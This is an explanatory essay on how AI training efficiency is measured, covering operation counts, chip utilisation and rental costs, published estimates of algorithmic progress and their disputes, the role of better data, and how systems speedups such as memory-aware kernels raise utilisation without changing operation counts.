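# Systems speedups and algorithmic change: how to classify and measure gains in AI efficiency

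## From money to a trained model: the quantities involved

The cost of building an AI model of a given ability falls from year to year for several reasons. Researchers find model designs and training recipes that need less arithmetic. Engineers rewrite software so that the same chips do more arithmetic per second. Chip makers release faster chips, and developers choose better training text. Writers on the subject usually call the researchers' gains "algorithmic progress", but they disagree on whether the term should also cover the engineers' speedups. To see why this disagreement matters, one has to know what a training run consists of and what its owner pays for.

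### Training, inference and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion. The function takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the parameters. Software runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or, in recent training runs, tens of trillions. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce tokens for users, during which the parameters don't change.

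A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference as long as the model has users. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) cites an NVIDIA estimate that inference makes up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload, and an Amazon Web Services claim of 90%. Both figures are old and come from vendors, so they show little more than that inference is the larger share. Training is still easier to start with, because a training run ends and its size is often published.

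Researchers usually measure a language model's progress in training by its loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, note that loss correlates well with performance on many practical tasks and seems to improve smoothly as models grow.

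A scaling law is a formula for that smooth improvement. Researchers fit it to many training runs, then use it to predict the loss of a further run from the size of the model and the number of training tokens. They can also use it to calculate how much arithmetic is needed to reach a given loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) uses such laws to find the best division of a fixed amount of arithmetic between a larger model and more text. One of its fits gives 67 billion parameters as the best model size for 6.9 × 10²³ operations, while another gives the same size for 1.7 × 10²⁴. Yet for the amount of arithmetic used to train GPT-3, both put the best size somewhere between 10 and 67 billion parameters, far below GPT-3's actual size. If that is right, OpenAI could have reached the same loss with less arithmetic, on the same chips, by training a smaller model on more text.

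### What an operation count contains

An operation, or FLOP, is one floating-point addition or multiplication, that is, one step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Researchers rarely meter the operations of a training run. They work them out from a formula. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to shift the parameters afterwards (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again, or 4. The total is therefore about 6 operations per parameter per token:

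C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues multiply 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens by 6 and get 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Inference needs no backward pass, so each token that GPT-3 reads or writes costs about 2 × 174.6 billion, or 350 billion, operations.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses this convention and extends it to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from text it has written. Each token then takes 8 operations per parameter, because the model has to generate the token as well as learn from it, or 10 if a second copy of the model checks the output. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to recent open models, including Qwen3-1.7B. That model has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters,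 but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.7 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than for GPT-3.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the missing term as 12 × layers × width × sequence length, per token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, so attention adds just under 3% to its count, which is small enough to ignore. Attention matters more for smaller models with longer sequences. In the set-up of *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), with about 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, it makes up 22% of the total. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* lists Trinity Large with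 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, so using the full number would make the count about 30 times too high.

The count contains no information about time. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) states that it reports compute from the formula instead of from measured chip time, so that differences between implementations do not affect the comparison. This is sensible for comparing models, but it also means that a run on badly written software gets the same number as a run on excellent software.

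### Peak speed, number formats and utilisation

Developers train large models on accelerator chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which do many multiplications and additions at once. A chip's peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second that its maker says it can perform. This speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but faster to store, move and multiply. NVIDIA (2022) stated that the new 8-bit format on its H100 chip halves storage and doubles throughput compared with 16 bits.

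A chip maker's stated speed may not apply to ordinary training. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but that speed requires "sparsity", a feature that doubles the speed of networks whose weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. Researchers who measure ordinary training use the figure without sparsity, which is half as large; *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 989.4 trillion.

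No real run reaches the peak. Utilisation (model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU) is the share of peak speed that a model's own arithmetic takes up, and one finds it from the speed of training:

u = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak speed

An H100 training GPT-3 at 40% utilisation processes about 380 tokens a second. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this utilisation can be calculated from just the model's design and the observed throughput, without a sensor on the chip. The calculation includes only the operations that the model strictly requires. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, which keeps the chip busy but doesn't count towards utilisation.

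Utilisation is low mainly because data reach the arithmetic units too slowly. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it could do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Unless the software reuses each byte many times, the arithmetic units sit idle. In a large cluster, the chips also have to exchange results over a network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that placing a job carelessly across a cluster of 512 GPUs can by itself slow the job down two- to threefold.

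The same book gives a rule of thumb that a training run should exceed 40%, and lists 46% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Reported runs often fall well short of that. GPT-3's run, on the older V100 chip, delivered 24.6 trillion operations per second per chip out of a possible 125 trillion, or about 20%, according to Patterson and colleagues. The figure can be just as low on newer hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a recent run on NVIDIA's much newer B300 chips, and 18% after allowing for slow stretches when the run restarted. So 40% describes a well-tuned run, and it would be wrong to assume it for a run whose developer has published no figure.

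Utilisation can be far lower in inference. To generate one token for one user, a chip must fetch every parameter from memory, but it does only two operations with each. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte fetched. An H100 could do 295 in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so its utilisation cannot exceed about 0.3%. Serving many requests together raises this limit, because each fetched parameter is used for all of them. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) compares a simple implementation of an audio model with one that serves requests together, both on a single H100. Output rose from 53 to 5,695 tokens a second, and utilisation rose from about 0.1% to about 10%.

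Utilisation figures can mislead because papers divide by different peak speeds. *Evaluating MFU* uses the peak for the format actually in use. *Format-Aware Fusion* trains in 4-bit but divides by the 16-bit peak, and states that the result measures effective throughput, not how fully the 4-bit hardware is occupied. An 8-bit run that delivers 396 trillion useful operations per second on an H100 has a utilisation of 40% by the 16-bit peak and 20% by the 8-bit peak. The run costs the same either way, because the bill depends only on the product of peak speed and utilisation.

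### The bill for a training run

These quantities combine into one identity:

cost = C / (P × u) × p

C is the number of operations needed to reach a given performance, P is the peak speed of one chip, u is the utilisation, and p is the price of one chip for one second. A chip does P × u useful operations per second, so training takes C / (P × u) chip-seconds and costs p × C / (P × u).

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. An H100 running in 16-bit at 40% utilisation delivers 0.4 × 989 trillion, or about 396 trillion, useful operations per second. The same training run on H100s would take 794 million chip-seconds, which is about 220,000 chip-hours, or a little over nine days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $440,000.

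Patterson and colleagues report that OpenAI's actual run used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, which comes to 3.55 million chip-hours. That is 16 times as many as in the example. The example's faster chip accounts for a factor of 7.9 and its higher utilisation for a factor of 2.0. Both runs use the same number of operations, so the operation count does not reflect any of this saving.

The $2 is a round number, and on the low side of the market in late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm's broader index, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, stood at $2.82 in November 2026. The figure also depends on which prices are counted. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74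 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for an index of actual transactions and $3.53 for the median advertised rate. At the advertised rate, the example would cost about $780,000. Prices were still rising that autumn. Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that the cloud provider Nebius raised its rates for some NVIDIA chips by 17–21% from October. The price p can change by a third or more while the chip, the software and the model stay the same, so anyone who infers technical progress from prices has to allow for that.

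The identity covers the cost of renting chips for one final training run. It leaves out salaries, data, and earlier failed or exploratory runs. Patterson and colleagues describe those earlier runs as a real cost that developers rarely report.

### Two ways to halve the bill

Suppose a researcher finds a training recipe that reaches GPT-3's performance with half the operations. In a separate case, an engineer keeps the original recipe and doubles the utilisation.

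| | Operations (C) | Utilisation (u) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on H100s | 3.14 × 10²³ | 40% | 220,000 | $440,000 |
| Half the operations | 1.57 × 10²³ | 40% | 110,000 | $220,000 |
| Twice the utilisation | 3.14 × 10²³ | 80% | 110,000 | $220,000 |

A utilisation of 80% is well above the training figures given here, though a rise from 20% to 40% is ordinary. The researcher's discovery and the engineer's each halve the cost, saving whoever pays $220,000. Only the researcher's discovery appears in an operation count or in "effective compute", which multiplies the operations performed by the savings from better methods.

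Forecasters who project past gains forward need an answer because utilisation can never exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows how far C can fall. Laboratories have to decide whether their next hire should work on training recipes or chip software. Policymakers who write rules in terms of operation counts need to know which gains those counts don't reflect.

Published figures for AI efficiency gains do not all measure the same thing. An essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, which excludes gains in hardware utilisation. It adds that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for this, because better data may account for most of the fall. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses "compute multiplier" for both better model designs and more efficient use of hardware.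 The training compute estimates that Epoch AI collected have error bars that run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The essay attributes most of that width to limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, but some of the underlying studies also try to exclude models trained on synthetic text or on the output of larger models.

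## Algorithmic progress as fewer operations for the same result

The most widely used measure of AI efficiency depends only on C, the number of operations in a training run. This measure, the operation saving, is the number of operations an older method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, divided by the number a newer method needs. If a method from 2020 takes 10²³ operations to reach some loss and a method from 2024 takes 10²¹, the saving is 100×.

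### From AlexNet to effective compute

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this measure to neural networks in 2020. Computer scientists had long judged sorting methods by how much work they need to sort a list, and Hernandez and Brown adapted the idea by holding performance constant. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. They then worked out, mostly from open-source versions of later models, how many operations each one needed to reach that accuracy.

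AlexNet needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times fewer, MobileNet (2017) 11 times fewer, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times fewer, or about 6 × 10¹⁵. The requirement therefore halved every 15 or 16 months. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, beat a three-year-old translation system with 61 times fewer operations. The game-playing program AlphaZero matched its predecessor a year later with 8 times fewer.

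Hernandez and Brown also considered training cost in dollars, but thought it a less direct measure of algorithmic progress because it also reflects better chips, higher utilisation and changes in cloud infrastructure. Their definition deliberately excludes both systems speedups and the first appearance of an ability. AlexNet therefore scores a saving of 1×, although reaching that performance at all was arguably the larger achievement.

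Effective compute is the number of operations a run performs, multiplied by the operation saving relative to a reference year. Hernandez and Brown compared it to adjusting dollars for inflation, since an operation in 2019 yielded more performance than one in 2012. If a run performs 10²⁴ operations with methods that need 100 times fewer operations than the reference methods, its effective compute is 10²⁶, the number of operations the old methods would have needed to do as well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth from better chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms into a single rate for effective compute, which it puts at about 10× a year. This multiplication is valid only if a better method saves the same factor in a small run as in a large one.

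### The scaling law behind the eight-month figure

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a formula to many models at once instead of following one performance level through time. They collected over 400 models whose loss on one of three standard bodies of text was known. The fit also required each model's publication date, parameter count and number of training tokens, which were available for 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023.

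Their starting point is the scaling law from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of these terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

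This law describes one method at one time. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D by an effective model size and an effective amount of data:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are yearly growth rates. A model published after Y₀ then behaves like a model from the reference year with more parameters and more text. Fitting the formula to the 231 models gives values for α′ and β′. (The preferred version sets E to zero, because the data could not pin it down, and lets A and B differ between the three bodies of text.)

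The halving time takes two more steps. Effective model size doubles when e^(α′T) = 2, which happens after T = ln 2 / α′ years. Effective data likewise doubles after ln 2 / β′ years. Since the number of operations is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates and doubles after

T = ln 2 / (α′ + β′)

As a hypothetical example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. Doubling effective compute is equivalent to halving the operations needed to reach a fixed loss.

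The preferred fit gives a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best together give 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. These estimates are the source of the usual figure of eight months, which equals a saving of 2.8× a year and which people round to 3×.

At this rate, the saving from 2014 to 2023 comes to about 22,000×. Developers also increased the number of operations they performed about a million-fold over those years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues warn against relying on the 22,000× figure. Their data do not directly show a saving of even 10,000×, since nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough to compare. In a separate calculation of how much each factor lowered the loss, larger models and more text account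 for 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5–40%.

The formula assumes that a method's quality depends only on its date, and that better methods multiply N and D by the same factor at every size. The data give little support to the second assumption, because versions of the formula in which α and β change over time predicted the held-out models about as well as the preferred version. So the historical record cannot show whether better methods shift the whole curve or make it steeper.

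### What an operation count cannot register

This calculation uses only each model's loss, date, N and D. It does not include the chips used or the hours they ran, so utilisation does not affect the result, as with any operation count.

The formula also doesn't account for number format, because switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers changes neither N nor D. If the lower precision raises the loss slightly, the switch even counts as a step backwards.

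Memory traffic is the oddest omission, because Ho and colleagues don't seem to have intended it. Their introduction names FlashAttention among the improvements that drive progress. FlashAttention computes the same attention result while moving less data in and out of the chip's memory. Because it doesn't change N or D, their measure doesn't capture it directly. It can capture only indirect effects, for instance if faster attention leads developers to train on longer passages and the loss falls as a result.

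Because 6 × N × D leaves out attention, a design that did less arithmetic there would also reduce the operations actually performed without changing the calculated total. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using software to count the operations in each run, but a historical study has to use what old papers reported.

### Benchmark, threshold and direction

Even when everyone counts operations, the measured saving depends on choices about how to set up the comparison. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, discusses three of them in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024).

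The measured rate of progress depends partly on the benchmark. Loss on standard text fell fairly steadily over the years. The length of text that a model can handle at once grew slowly until about 2022, when FlashAttention arrived, and then grew rapidly. Measuring progress by text length would therefore show a burst that would hardly appear in loss.

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the performance threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how quickly the operations needed for image classification halved at several levels of accuracy. At 60% accuracy, roughly AlexNet's level by their measure, the operations needed halved every 7.7 months. At 80% they halved every 6.7 months, and at 88%, close to the best models of the day, every 0.67 months. Over a year, that last rate would reduce the operations needed by a factor of about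 250,000, which is implausible. A likely cause is that only a few models had reached 88%, all within a short time, so the trend was fitted to very little data.

The same absurd result occurs with language models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month for a year would multiply to 5¹², or about 244 million. Fitting one formula to all models, as Ho and colleagues did, avoids picking a threshold, but the answer then depends on the formula having the right shape.

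The measured saving can also depend on the direction of the comparison. One can ask how many more operations a 2020 method would need to match a 2024 model, or how many fewer a 2024 method would need to match a 2020 model. These questions have the same answer only if the saving is the same at every scale, though people often treat them as interchangeable. In 2024, Ho knew of little reliable experimental evidence on whether the saving changes with scale.

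### Yearly rates published up to 2026

Later studies use more recent models and generally find faster rates. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to follow one threshold for long. To get around this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one common scale. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The common scale makes it possible to measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

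Aaron Scher used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. For each of several capability levels, he fit a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute used to reach that level. The median slope is 16× a year, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each level is 60×. He calls this "catch-up" progress because it measures how fast developers reduce the compute needed for a capability that some model already has.

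*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) report much lower rates, based on their own experiments instead of published results. The table gives all of these rates and a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Its entries for the historical studies follow Epoch AI's 2026 list. Pre-training is the main run on large amounts of text, and post-training is everything after it, such as reinforcement learning.

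| Estimate | Basis | Saving per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Published models, 2012–2023, pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Common capability scale, mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× (across model families) |
| The same, ordinary regression | As above | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| The same, direct observation | As above | 10× | 2–400× (range) |
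| Scher (MIRI, 2025) | Models of 2023–2025, including some post-training | 16× median, 60× weighted; 20× expected for the next year | 2–200× (80%, for the expectation) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Anson Ho's own guess (2026) | Judgement, all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (if one key slope changes by 25%) |
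| Patel and Han | Experiments at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The interval for Gundlach and colleagues is a conversion of their sensitivity test to a yearly rate. It is not a confidence interval.

Documents written for policymakers quote from this literature selectively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2–6× a year, which matches the halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months in the original paper by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's recalculation with more data widened the interval to 1.5–64×, so the report's range now looks too narrow. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses government limits on training compute, gives 3× to 60×. That range covers the central estimates of different studies and does not include the uncertainty within each study.

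Estimates can also match without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that all give 3–4× a year and argues that they measure three different things, two related to training and one to the price of inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead pools four estimates and treats the closeness of a training rate and a hardware-adjusted inference rate as a sign that they agree. The first paper has the better case, because two different quantities can easily grow at similar rates for a few years.

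### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 formula assumes that all labs in a given year have equally good methods. Parker Whitfill criticizes this assumption in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Labs choose how much compute and text to use partly based on how good their methods are, which can bias the estimate upward or downward.

If the laboratories with the most compute and text also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes only the text, so it attributes some of the methods' effect to text. This makes the estimate of β too large and the estimated rate of progress in methods too low. If a laboratory with better methods instead scales up less, because it can already beat its rivals with a modest dataset, the formula underestimates the effect of text and overestimates the rate of progress.

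Whitfill proved that the error has these signs under mild assumptions, then simulated it with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The formula returned 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed methods vary between laboratories.

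The only numerical clue points to the second case, although the first sounds more natural and would mean that the usual figure is too low. In controlled experiments, where the researcher decides how much text each model gets, β is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Because the yearly rate has β in its denominator, a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If that error carried over to the whole estimate, an eight-month halving time would become six years.

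Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. Anson Ho has since described the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The objection means that the confidence intervals in the table understate the uncertainty, because they were calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct, but it does not establish that progress is slow. Whitfill suggests addressing the problem with experiments in which the researcher, rather than the laboratory, chooses the compute and the method.

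### Which inventions produced the saving

Gundlach and colleagues did this for the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. They first defined the saving as a function of scale. If the old method uses C operations and the new one does equally well with C / f(C), then f(C) is the saving at scale C. Earlier studies mostly assumed that f is constant.

Their first experiments are ablations, in which they swap one component of a modern model for its older counterpart and count how many more operations the model needs to reach the same loss. The model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The newer position encoding, which represents the order of the tokens, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original. A newer activation function, the non-linear step in each layer, reduced them by a factor of 1.17. Rescaling the numbers before each step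 instead of after it gave a factor of 1.87, and using the optimiser AdamW instead of plain gradient descent gave 1.67. Different schedules for the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, differed by less than 5%.

The combined saving is smaller than the product of these factors, although people usually assume the two are equal. Going from an LSTM (the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer) to a modern Transformer saved 7.9×, while the product of the separate steps is 21.7×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T did, because its other parts do not fit the engine. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributes.

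They also included estimates from other papers for changes they could not test: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3× for better text and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is still below 100×. The 2024 study's estimate of 22,000× is about 290 times as large.

To look for it, they trained whole families of models of different sizes: Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text and with learning rates tuned for each family. They set the unavoidable part of the loss at 1.9 and fitted the rest:

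Modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM is scale-dependent, because its larger exponent makes its loss fall faster as C grows. The Transformer needed 7.9 times fewer operations than the LSTM to bring L − 1.9 down to 3.4, and 29 times fewer to bring it down to 2.5. But a Transformer with four components reverted to their older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so those later refinements reduce operations by about the same factor at any size.

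Anson Ho's question about direction can also be answered with these fits. The modern Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ operations using about 14 times fewer, but an LSTM would need about 37 times more operations to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁷. If the fits are extended to the scale of 2023, the two ratios differ by a factor of about ten.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide operations between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 scaling laws (known as "Chinchilla", after the model trained with them) showed that model size and training text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues used the published formulas, without training any models, to calculate how many more operations the earlier advice requires for the same result. At 2023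 scale it requires 3.7 times as many, which is within the 2–4× range that Ho and colleagues had calculated. Both figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the developer knows whether they did.

At the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the pieces are:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's recipe
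- 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6× from everything else, including mixture-of-experts

Together they give a gain of about 3,360× (6,930× in the paper's first version, from November 2025). Because the factors multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, with the Transformer alone at 72%.

Gundlach and colleagues say this leaves a gap of only 6.5× between their 3,360× and the 2024 study's 22,000×. That is somewhat generous, because their figure covers eleven years at 2.1× a year, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated theirs for 2014 to 2023. An eight-month halving time over eleven years would give about 90,000×, making the gap closer to 30×.

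### How far the extrapolation carries

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, according to Epoch AI, so the figure for 2023 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a very large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% but kept the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they varied the exponent without fixing the curve to any measured point, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, though the curve then also fit poorly within the range they had tested.

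The LSTM's exponent is particularly doubtful. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune large Transformers, but hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind the Transformer more slowly. The final experiments were also small, taking three days on eight V100 chips.

Other evidence partly supports the result. At 2017 scale, the fits imply that the Transformer saved about 77×, not far from the 61× that Hernandez and Brown found in translation. But the 2024 study estimated the Transformer's contribution at only 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, which Epoch AI describes as almost two years of ordinary progress. That estimate is hard to reconcile with 352×. However, the 2024 calculation assumed that a Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed proportion at every size, so it could not have detected a steeper slope.

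*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that a single multiplier is the wrong model. This seems about right for the direction of the effect, since the gap between LSTM and Transformer visibly widens within the range they tested. But "conclusively" is too strong for the size of the effect, given a range from 485 to 35,860.

The same paper compares two models of how better methods and more compute combine. In the usual model, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute, so doubling A helps at any compute budget. In an extreme alternative, capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller, so once A exceeds T, better methods don't help without more compute. Reality is probably somewhere between the two, and exactly where affects whether automated AI research could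 speed itself up without more chips.

Scale-dependent gains also change what a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1× a year, and as runs got larger, so did the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, even in years without new algorithms. A historical study that compares models by date counts this growing advantage as steady algorithmic progress.

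Gundlach and colleagues also consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The operation saving of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers. A statement such as "algorithms improve 3× a year" is therefore incomplete without the reference method and the scale of the comparison.

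### How much of the gain is better data

Better training text reduces the number of operations needed for a given performance, just as a better optimiser does. The 2024 study could not separate the two effects, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, so its "algorithmic progress" includes both. Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the gain comes from data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they care about. They also pay large sums for this data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion.

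Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, can greatly reduce the operations needed for a similar result. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. But part of this reduction appears only because the small model's count excludes the operations used to train its teacher.

Data also explains why models improved over a year in which training compute did not grow much, as Epoch AI observed in 2026. Scale-dependent gains could hardly have caused that improvement, because they need larger training runs. Against the data explanation, some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic text still find very fast progress. The 2024 study attributed more of the gain to effective data than to effective model size, but this is weak support because Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure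 can reverse the result.

To test the claim directly, Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the operations needed for the same result by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

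Their figure for both changes together is 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, about three times as much. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall in their experiments, where multiplication predicted 21.7× and the combined gain was 7.9×. Multiplying published gains for single inventions is therefore likely to overstate the total.

The result is good evidence for Millidge's claim at small scale, but it may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, which is much less of a problem for a large model. Large runs also need so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. The result depends on the choice of benchmarks too. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the older web text, probably because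 the tests consist of ordinary English prose. The experiment left out synthetic text and newly commissioned expert data, which may be where laboratories now gain most. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although its creators claimed 10× for their new collection.

Patel and Han also caution against concluding from the 3.7× figure that research on models mattered little. In their view, its main contribution was to make larger runs possible. As models, passages of text and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out or the run takes too long, and much of the work on models has addressed these problems. They include FlashAttention and other kernel-level speedups in that work. This work need not reduce the operations needed for a given result, so a measure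 of operations saved captures little or none of its benefit.

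## Systems speedups: getting more from the same chips

A systems speedup changes how a computation runs on chips but leaves what is computed essentially unchanged. In the cost identity, it raises the utilisation u, while the operation count C stays the same or rises a little. These speedups are possible because a chip's arithmetic units sit idle for much of a training run, usually because the data they need hasn't reached them yet.

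### The memory-or-arithmetic limit

A chip can move data and do arithmetic at the same time. If the software overlaps the two perfectly, each step of the computation takes as long as the slower one:

time = max(operations / P, bytes / W)

P is the chip's peak speed, and W is the number of bytes per second it can move to or from its main memory. The two times are equal when a step does P / W operations for every byte it moves. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, this break-even ratio is the 295 operations per byte from the first section. A step below this ratio is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not shorten it, while a step above it is compute-bound. The older A100 has a break-even ratio between 156 and 208, depending on the version, so a step can be compute-bound on an A100 and memory-bound on an H100.

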